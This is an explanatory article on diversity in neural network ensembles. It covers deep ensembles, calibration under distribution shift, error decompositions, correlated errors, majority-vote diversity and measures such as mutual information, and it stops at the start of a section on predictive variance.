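# Diversity in Neural Network Ensembles: Uncertainty and Robustness under Distribution Shift

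## What an ensemble is and how its members can differ

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, that together produce one prediction, usually by voting or averaging their outputs. For neural networks, the idea goes back at least to Hansen and Salamon's *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990). They used cross-validation, which means testing on data held back from training, to choose a network's architecture and settings. They then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error.

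For years afterwards, people used ensembles mainly to improve accuracy, and teams in image-recognition contests routinely combined several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), three researchers at DeepMind, gave ensembles a second use in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They used the members' combined output to measure how far to trust a prediction. Their deep ensembles consist of networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. A decade later, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard among methods for estimating uncertainty.

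Both uses depend on diversity, which is how much the members' predictions, and above all their errors, differ on the same inputs. An ensemble of five identical copies of a network makes the same predictions as one copy but uses five times the compute.

### From an input to a probability

A neural-network classifier is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the pixel values of an image and produces one score per class. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so the outputs are positive and add to 1. A classifier of handwritten digits might assign 0.90 to "3", 0.07 to "8" and the remaining 0.03 to the other eight digits. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

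Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which for one labelled example equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.90, 0.69 when p is 0.50, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

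Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that 70% of the images with a certain smudged shape are 3s and the rest are 8s. A network that assigns a probability of 0.70 to "3" has an average loss of 0.61 on these images, and one that assigns 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39.

Real networks fall short of this ideal. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so a well-calibrated classifier gets 80% of its predictions right when it states 80% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that guessed at random among ten equally common digits, always stating 10% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated but have no practical value. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions into bins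 by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with more weight on fuller bins. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 15 bins on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A single network had a calibration error of 0.034, an average gap of 3.4 percentage points, while a deep ensemble of four such networks had a calibration error of 0.007.

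### The deep ensemble recipe

To build a deep ensemble, one picks an architecture and creates M copies of it, each with its own random initial weights. Each copy then trains on the whole training set, with the examples shuffled into its own random order and no contact with the other copies. A number called the random seed fixes both the initial weights and the order, so "a different seed" is shorthand for a different training run of the same recipe. In use, every member processes the input and the ensemble averages the resulting probabilities:

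p(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Here x is the input, y a class, and pₘ the output of member m. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended M = 5 as a default. Their method also had an optional step that added slightly perturbed copies of the training examples. This step helped on some datasets but not others, and "deep ensemble" now usually means the version without it.

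Older ensemble methods used extra steps to make members differ. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N, which on average include only about 63% of the distinct examples. Neural networks do better with more data, and in the 2016 experiments bagging made the ensemble worse. Random initial weights and random shuffling made the members differ enough, because a neural network's loss has many low points and training from a new start generally ends at a different one.

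The gains in accuracy shrank as networks were added. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, two networks together 20.5%, five 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. Adding the second network reduced the error by 1.7 percentage points, while adding the sixth through tenth reduced it by 0.4 points in total. Computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks.

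### Distribution shift

All of those ImageNet figures come from test images similar to the training images. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or labels a model encounters in use follow a different pattern from those in the training data. Inputs that follow the training pattern are in-distribution, and those that do not are out-of-distribution. The shift can take several forms, and an ensemble may handle some better than others.

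The inputs may be corrupted. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with degradations such as added noise, at five levels of severity. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a single network that classified 94.1% of the clean photographs correctly and 55.8% of those at the highest severity. Its calibration error rose from 0.034 to 0.323 because its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

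The population may change while the task stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, the task is to find tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals. Standard networks reached 93.2% accuracy on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, and 70.3% on images from a hospital that had not. The two figures come from different test sets, so some of the gap may be due to harder images at the new hospital. Accuracy there also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

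When the population changes, a model's errors can be mostly of one kind. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still flagged 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of the healthy ones. If every member of an ensemble over-diagnosed pneumonia in this way, averaging their predictions would not correct the error.

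An input may also belong to a class absent from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. A softmax over ten digits has no output for "none of these", so any label is wrong, and the best response is to spread the probability evenly. The researchers measured this spread by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. Entropy on the letters rose as they added members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

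### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even with a perfect model. For example, some handwritten digits could be either a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a larger model could reduce it. A digit classifier's uncertainty about an image of a letter is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the division is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variability can count as aleatoric for one model and epistemic for another with better input features.

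A single output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble's average can be 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7" on both an ambiguous scrawl and an unfamiliar symbol. On the scrawl, every member may output 0.5 and 0.5, because the training data contained similar scrawls with both labels. On the symbol, half the members may assign nearly all the probability to "1" and the other half to "7", because nothing in training determined the answer. The averages are identical, so only the disagreement between members distinguishes the cases. This is why disagreement is read as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Later sections give the formulas.

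Disagreement between members captures only part of an ensemble's uncertainty. The members share their training data and architecture, so their disagreement reflects little besides the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the uncertainty from this randomness with the uncertainty from which examples happened to be in the training set. Training randomness was the larger source in those experiments, and the deep ensemble's estimates tracked it closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But if the shared data and architecture lead to the same mistake from every seed, the members won't disagree about it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), which applied ensembles to engineering simulation, likewise points out that members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even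 when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### Weights, functions and errors

Whether members "differ" depends on what one compares: their weights, the functions they compute, or the errors they make.

Two networks can have different weights and still produce the same outputs. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives an example from image networks, whose layers consist of small pattern detectors called filters. Reordering the filters within one layer and rearranging the adjacent layers to match changes the positions of the weights, but the network still returns the same output for every possible image.

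A network's function is its full mapping from inputs to probabilities. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared both the weights and the functions of networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared functions by the fraction of test images on which two networks gave different labels. Networks from different random starts had weights almost at right angles and gave different labels on many images. The researchers then generated variants of one trained network by moving its weights in various ways. Some variants had weights far from the original's but made similar predictions, so distance between weights was a poor guide to distance between functions.

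Two functions can also agree on one set of inputs and disagree on another. Many functions fit a finite training set about equally well, and nothing in the loss makes them agree on other inputs. Ensemble members that behave alike on ordinary test images may therefore differ on corrupted ones, and only testing them on corrupted images can show whether they do.

A member's errors depend on both its function and the true labels. If two classifiers give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, both may be right, or they may have made a shared error, meaning one that both make. Members' functions can also differ without any difference in their errors, as when one gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.70, so both classify the input correctly.

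An ensemble combines its members' outputs rather than their weights, so differences in weights matter only to the extent that they change the functions the members compute. The ensemble's accuracy depends on which inputs each member gets wrong.

### Three classifiers and ten inputs

For example, three classifiers each assign the same ten inputs to one of two classes. Each makes three errors, so each is 70% accurate. The ensemble takes the majority vote, so it gets an input wrong only when at least two members do.

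| Where the errors fall | Inputs with two or more wrong votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three members err on the same three inputs | 3 | 7 of 10 correct |
| No two members err on the same input | 0 | 10 of 10 correct |
| Two members err together on each of four inputs, and one errs alone on a fifth | 4 | 6 of 10 correct |
| Errors fall independently | 2.16 on average | 7.84 of 10 on average |

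Suppose three members each classify 7 of 10 inputs correctly, and the ensemble takes a majority vote. If their errors are identical, the ensemble also gets 7 right. If their errors never overlap, nine inputs receive one wrong vote each, and the ensemble gets all 10 right. The worst possible result is 6 of 10, which happens when the errors pair up so that two wrong votes outvote one correct vote. This result comes from *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, which works out the best and worst results possible for members of a given accuracy. It shows that disagreement alone does not guarantee a better vote. Two members disagree on 3.3 inputs on average in this worst case and on none when all the errors coincide, yet the ensemble gets one fewer input right.

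A deep ensemble averages its members' probabilities instead of counting their votes, so each member's confidence affects the prediction. With two classes, if two members give the correct class a probability of 0.45 and the third gives it 0.90, a majority vote is wrong, but the average is 0.60 and the ensemble is right. Averaging can also do worse than voting. If the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10, the vote is right, but the average is 0.43 and the ensemble is wrong.

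Kuncheva and colleagues also listed all 28 arrangements for three members that each get six of ten inputs right. The vote beats the individual members in 12 arrangements, equals them in 11 and falls below them in 5. These counts cannot show which arrangements real classifiers tend to produce, because that depends on how the members' errors arise.

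## Why combining different predictions reduces error

The gain from a majority vote depends on exactly which inputs each member gets wrong. Averaging is easier to analyse, because when an ensemble predicts a number, such as a temperature or a price, a few lines of algebra give the exact gain on every input.

### Squared error

Suppose that each member predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value, or target. The key result comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). Let y be the target, fₘ the prediction of member m, and f̄ the mean of the M predictions, which is the ensemble's output. Each member's error then has two parts:

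fₘ − y = (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (fₘ − f̄)², (f̄ − y)² and a cross term, 2(fₘ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The cross term disappears on averaging over the members, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₘ − y)² − average of (fₘ − f̄)²

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus the spread of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread "ambiguity", so the formula is known as the ambiguity decomposition. The spread is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members.

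Suppose the target is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The ensemble predicts the mean, 11, so its squared error is 1. The members' predictions differ from 11 by 3, 0 and 3, so their spread is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus this spread, 7 − 6 = 1.

| Members' predictions (target 10) | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
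|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 16.67 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 5, 11, 17 | 25 | 24 | 1 |

In the second row, all three members predict too high. Averaging removes the small differences between them but leaves the bias they share, so the ensemble is still off by 4. In the third row, the spread is four times as large as in the first, but the ensemble's error is no lower because the average member error rose as much as the spread did. More spread lowers the ensemble's error only if the average member error rises by less than the spread does.

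The formula for the spread does not include the target, so one can measure the spread on unlabelled inputs. If the target in the first row were 20, the spread would still be 6, but the average member error would be 87 and the ensemble's error 81. Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the average member error is at least as large as the spread. A large spread therefore means that the members' average error is large. When the spread is small, the members may all be correct, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

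Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to decide which training examples to label. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, starting from one example. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest spread to the training set. The resulting ensembles had clearly lower error than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples, and their results varied less from run to run.

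They had less success when they tried to reduce error by increasing the spread itself. They held back a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each network, expecting the added disagreement to outweigh the harm from training on less data. The ensemble's error was the same as with no examples held back, and in other set-ups holding examples back sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

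### Correlated errors and the effective number of members

The decomposition describes a given set of predictions, so predicting how much another member will help requires an assumption about how the members' errors vary together. The simplest assumption is that each error has mean zero and variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The errors have no linear relationship when ρ = 0 and rise and fall together exactly when ρ = 1.

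The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With M members there are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by M and its variance by M², so the variance of the average error is

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

The second term shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows, but the first, ρσ², stays the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes ρσ² as a variance floor because adding equally correlated members cannot bring the error below it.

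An average of K independent errors would have variance σ²/K. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for K gives the effective number of members:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Variance of a five-member average | Effective number for M = 5 | Limit for very large M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 1.09 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce variance about as much as 1.7 independent ones. Even a thousand members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent estimates is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for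 correlated right-or-wrong votes.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the formula to five language models that each judged whether software packages involved cryptography. If the models had answered independently, the number of positive votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, so the five models were worth roughly 5/3.1 = 1.6 independent evaluations. This calculation uses the models' answers rather than their errors, so it also counts agreement on correct answers as redundancy and would treat five perfect models as one.

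Under the same assumptions, the expected spread equals the variance of one member minus the variance of the average, or (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)σ². For five members, this is 0.8σ² when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.08σ² when their correlation is 0.9. A small spread can therefore come from small errors (low σ²) or from highly correlated ones (high ρ), and we cannot tell which from the spread alone.

If the members also share a bias b, as in the 13, 14, 15 example, b² adds to the error of every member and of the ensemble. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, measured this effect on California house prices using decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. An ensemble of 30 trees with no limit on depth had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias. Averaging had already removed nearly all the variance,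 so adding more trees of the same kind could barely reduce the error.

Combining different kinds of models can also reduce bias. If one architecture predicts 4 too high on average and another 4 too low, the average of their predictions has no bias. Wood and colleagues proved that averaging members from one model family does not change the bias, while mixing families with different average predictions makes the ensemble's bias lower than the average bias of its members. Mixing does not reduce a bias that all the families share.

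### Cross-entropy and two ways of pooling

For a classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p, whether an equally simple decomposition holds depends on how the ensemble combines its members' probabilities.

Arithmetic pooling is the ordinary average that deep ensembles use. Geometric pooling multiplies the M probabilities for a class and takes the M-th root. It then divides by Z, the total of these roots over all classes, so that the results add to 1:

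p_G(c) = [p₁(c) · p₂(c) · … · p_M(c)]^(1/M) / Z

For neural networks, this amounts to averaging the scores that enter the softmax and applying the softmax once.

Taking −log of both sides shows that when class c is correct, the pool's loss equals the members' average loss plus log Z. The spread, which is the members' average loss minus the pool's loss, is therefore −log Z. Z does not depend on which class is correct, so the spread doesn't either.

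The spread also has a meaning as a distance between predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = sum over classes c of p(c) · log[p(c)/q(c)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average extra cross-entropy from predicting q when the true probabilities are p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Geometric spread is the same for every class, so averaging it over classes with the weights p_G(c) leaves it unchanged. Writing out that average shows that geometric spread equals the members' mean KL divergence from the pool, KL(p_G‖pₘ), much as the spread for squared error is their mean squared distance from the average.

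Wood and colleagues showed that the two cases follow one pattern. For a broad family of losses, they define the ensemble's output as the prediction with the smallest average loss to its members. This is the mean for squared error and the geometric pool for cross-entropy. The ensemble's loss then always equals the average member loss minus a disagreement term that can be computed without labels. The earlier *Combining Predictors* had derived the KL version, identified a family of losses that split in this way, and proved that no others do. Wood and colleagues still list the exact conditions for this kind of split as an open question.

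With arithmetic pooling, the ensemble's loss still cannot exceed its members' average loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Here the convex function is −log, and the average is taken over the members' probabilities. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the difference between the two losses, called the Jensen gap, as its measure of diversity.

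For cross-entropy, however, the gap depends only on the probabilities that the members gave to the correct class, so computing it requires the label. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two members give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The arithmetic pool gives A a probability of 0.70. The geometric pool gives it 0.75, because the members' odds on A are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which have a geometric mean of 3 to 1.

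| Correct class | Average member loss | Geometric pool: loss | Geometric pool: spread | Arithmetic pool: loss | Arithmetic pool: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3993 | 0.2877 | 0.1116 | 0.3567 | 0.0426 |
| B | 1.4979 | 1.3863 | 0.1116 | 1.2040 | 0.2939 |

The geometric spread is 0.1116 in both rows, while the arithmetic spread is about seven times as large when B is correct as when A is correct. Geometric pooling therefore has the lower loss when A is correct, and arithmetic pooling has the lower loss when B is correct. On inputs like this one, arithmetic pooling has the lower expected loss if A is correct less than about 73% of the time.

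This difference matters for measuring diversity because labels are usually unavailable when an ensemble is in use. Ensembles that average probabilities generally rely on other label-free measures, such as mutual information, which the next section defines. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) instead uses geometric spread as its main measure. It divides the average member's avoidable loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, into the spread and the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. Disagreement among members reveals the spread but not the remaining loss, which includes every error they share.

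### Diversity and the quality of the members

Wood and colleagues also averaged the decomposition over many training runs. Apart from noise in the labels, the ensemble's expected loss then equals the members' average bias plus their average variance, minus their diversity. They argue that maximising diversity is the wrong aim, because changes that increase it often increase bias or variance too.

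An experiment on handwritten digits compared ensembles of small networks, which had 20 internal units each, to ensembles of larger networks, which had 100. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members had less bias and less variance.

How well diversity predicts an ensemble's gain over its average member depends on what else varies. When the researchers changed only the number of digit-classification networks, diversity explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy gain. In an experiment with ten decision trees of varying depth, it explained only about 59%, because depth also changed each tree's bias and variance. A high correlation between diversity and performance in one set of ensembles is therefore weak evidence that making another set more diverse would improve its performance.

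The decompositions also hold for inputs from outside the training distribution, but the sizes of their terms can change. Mariet, in *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, found that diversity measures tracked ensemble loss on out-of-distribution tasks too, though less closely. Some training methods add a penalty based on these decompositions to make members' predictions differ more. A later section covers the drawbacks of these methods.

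### Helpful and harmful diversity in voting

Classification error counts a prediction as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. This loss is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that an ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its average member, and the vote can be less accurate.

In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues, three classifiers each label six of ten inputs correctly, so they make twelve errors in total. In the worst arrangement of these errors, two classifiers are wrong on each of six inputs, and the majority vote is correct on the other four, or 40%. In the best arrangement, one classifier is wrong on each of nine inputs and all three are wrong on the tenth, so the majority vote is correct on 90%. If the errors were independent, the majority vote would be correct 64.8% of the time.

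The two extremes differ in where the disagreement falls. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, divided it accordingly for two-class problems. Good diversity is disagreement on inputs where the majority is right. It lowers the ensemble's error relative to the average member's, because the dissenting members are wrong but do no harm. Bad diversity is disagreement on inputs where the majority is wrong, so the dissenting members are right but lose the vote. Each is the share of members who dissent, averaged over all inputs with the other kind of input counted as zero:

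vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

| Where the twelve errors fall | Average member error | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three members err on the same four inputs | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| In pairs on six inputs | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One on each of nine inputs, three on the tenth | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independently (expected values) | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.352 |

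In the second row, one member in three disagrees with the majority on six of the ten inputs, so the bad diversity is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20.

Majority voting can increase error only up to a limit. With three voters, each wrong decision requires at least two wrong votes, so the vote error cannot exceed 1.5 times the average member error. With more voters, the limit rises towards twice the average.

Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell good diversity from bad. Suppose two members vote for A and one votes for B. If A is correct, voting lowers the error from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If B is correct, voting raises it from 2/3 to 1. Wood and colleagues proved that, for classification error, the gain from combining labels depends on the true label under any combination rule.

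Ensemble size also affects votes differently from averages. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved that if members are interchangeable before training, as in a deep ensemble, and the loss is convex, adding members never raises the expected loss. For classification error, they assumed independent members and some further conditions, and found that as large ensembles grow, they keep improving on inputs where the prediction they converge to is right and keep getting worse where it is wrong.

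One experiment illustrated this with images of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as melanoma or a benign growth. The ensemble's members were copies of one network with different units randomly switched off. As the ensemble grew, cross-entropy fell steadily, but accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend, because it rose on the images where the limiting prediction was correct and fell on the others.

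The effective number of members is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which all voters copy a single vote with probability χ and otherwise vote independently. Every pair of votes has correlation χ, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/χ. If each voter is right 60% of the time and χ is 0.5, the effective number never exceeds 2. A very large group is nonetheless right about 80% of the time, because it is right 60% of the time when everyone copies and almost always when the votes are independent.

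Other patterns of dependence give much smaller gains. In a model from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, each voter has a score that combines a shared random part with a private one, and the voter is right when the score is positive. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote reaches only 64% accuracy, even with unlimited voters. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, since one is between votes and the other is between the scores behind them. Even so, the examples show that pairwise correlation alone does not determine a majority's accuracy, which depends on how often more than half the voters are wrong together.

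### The average member and the best member

All the guarantees above compare an ensemble with its average member. For squared error, the ensemble beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the difference between the average member error and the best member's error. With predictions of 13, 14 and 15 for a target of 10, the ensemble's error of 16 is below the members' average of 16.67, but the member that predicted 13 has an error of only 9. With predictions of 8, 11 and 14 for the same target, the ensemble and its best member both predict 11, so they have the same error.

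An ensemble is most likely to do worse than its best member when the members differ greatly in quality. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took the majority answer of 15 language models to legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes this to the models making the same mistakes. Unequal quality probably also contributed, because a simple majority gives the weakest model's answer as much weight as the strongest's.

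Weighting the members can reduce the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that their decomposition also holds for weighted averages, and that the best weight may be zero for a member that is very inaccurate or too similar to the others. Choosing weights, or choosing the single best member, depends on an estimate of each member's error, which usually requires labelled data. Under distribution shift, the member with the lowest error on labelled data from the training distribution may not be the best one on the new data.

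The members of a deep ensemble are trained the same way and tend to have similar average losses, so even modest differences between their predictions can be enough for the ensemble to outperform its best member. The size of this advantage depends mostly on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

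## How diversity is measured from disagreement

Error correlation is one of several measures of how much an ensemble's members differ. Some require the true label of every input, while others use only the members' predictions and so can be used on unlabelled data.

In the example below, two members assign ten inputs to class A or class B. Each outputs a probability for A and chooses A if that probability is above 0.5.

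| Inputs | True class | Member 1: probability of A | Member 2: probability of A | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | Both |
| 7 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both |
| 8 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Member 1 |
| 9 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | Member 2 |
| 10 | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |

Each member makes two errors, so both have an error rate of 20%. The main measures give these values:

| Measure | Definition | Needs labels? | Value here |
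|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Share of inputs to which two members give different labels | No | 0.20 |
| Disagreement-error ratio | Disagreement rate divided by the average error rate | Yes | 1.0 |
| Double fault | Share of inputs that both members get wrong | Yes | 0.10 |
| Error correlation | Correlation between two members' errors, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right | Yes | 0.375 |
| Predictive variance | Variance of the members' probabilities on an input, averaged over inputs | No | 0.019 |
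| Mutual information | Entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy, averaged over inputs | No | 0.065 bits |

In larger ensembles, the disagreement rate, double fault and error correlation are averages over all pairs of members. Predictive variance and mutual information use all the members at once.

### Measures based on right and wrong answers

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures that depend only on which members are right on which inputs. The pairwise ones start from four counts: inputs that both members get right (a), that only the first gets right (b), that only the second gets right (c), and that both get wrong (d). In the example these are 7, 1, 1 and 1. Double fault is d divided by the number of inputs, and the error correlation is

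(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = (7 − 1) / √(8 · 2 · 8 · 2) = 0.375

One version of disagreement between two members is the share of inputs on which exactly one is right, (b + c)/N, where b and c are the numbers of inputs that only the first or only the second member gets right, and N is the total number of inputs. With two classes, this equals the share of inputs on which the members predict different labels. With more classes, both members can be wrong and still predict different labels, and only a comparison of labels counts these cases as disagreement.

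*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) therefore splits double faults into those where the two wrong labels match and those where they differ. In its worked example, five models label three inputs, which makes 30 pairwise comparisons. Both models give the same wrong label in 12 of these and different wrong labels in 7. The split matters for voting because, if two of five members choose the correct class, that class wins when the other three each choose a different wrong class but loses when all three choose the same one.

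Kuncheva and Whitaker also tested whether the measures predict how much a majority vote gains over the best member. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the ensembles in the same order. In simulated ensembles whose members had similar accuracy and similar pairwise dependence, every measure had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the gain, ignoring the sign. They then trained 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers on measurements of breast tumours, and for these no correlation exceeded 0.38. Most of the measures ranked these ensembles almost identically, so choosing a different one would have helped little. The gains were small, which may have made them hard to predict.

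Part of the difficulty is that many of the measures stay the same when right and wrong answers are swapped. In an example from the same paper, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a second bad one makes the vote always wrong, but the average disagreement rate is 2/3 in both cases.

### Mutual information

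Comparing labels ignores the members' confidence. On input 9, their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which are close but give different labels because they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. On input 7, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, which are further apart but give the same label. Mutual information uses the probabilities instead of the labels.

The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over the classes c. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a two-class prediction has an entropy of 0 bits when it is certain and 1 bit when it is 50/50. Let p̄ be the average of the M members' predictions. Writing the first p̄(c) in its entropy as an average over members gives

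H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log p̄(c)

The members' average entropy is the same expression with log pₘ(c) in place of log p̄(c). Subtracting it leaves

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log[pₘ(c)/p̄(c)] = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The mutual information is the ensemble's entropy minus the average entropy of its members. It equals the members' average KL divergence from the ensemble, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when all the members predict the same probabilities. The ensemble's entropy is therefore the sum of the members' average entropy, which many researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information, which they read as epistemic uncertainty.

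Two pairs of members can have the same average prediction and very different mutual information:

| Members' probabilities of A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the ten-input example, mutual information is 0.53 bits on input 8, 0.09 on input 7 and 0.03 on input 9. Input 7 scores three times as high as input 9, although all the members give input 7 the same label.

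Mutual information gets its name from an imaginary experiment in which a member is picked at random and a class is then drawn at random using that member's probabilities. It measures how much knowing the drawn class reduces uncertainty, on average, about which member produced it. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, use this reading to show that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. The limit is 1 bit for two members and about 2.32 bits for five members and ten classes.

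High mutual information requires members that are individually confident, as Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If each member spreads its probability widely, their predictions cannot differ much, so mutual information can be low even on an input that none of them can classify. For this reason, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between members rather than ignorance. If five members all output 50/50 for an unfamiliar symbol because they have learned nothing about such symbols, their mutual information is still zero. A later section covers how well mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs in practice.

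Mutual information is also limited when the members are very confident. Suppose four of five members are certain of class A and the fifth gives B a probability of 0.1. The average entropy is 0.094 bits and the mutual information is 0.048 bits. Christensen and colleagues showed that when a finite ensemble is confident enough, mutual information must be smaller than average entropy. In their experiments with networks of 4 million to 41 million weights, mutual information's share of the ensemble's entropy fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. They attribute part of this fall to the limit, so a falling share does not by itself show that larger networks have learned more.

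### Predictive variance

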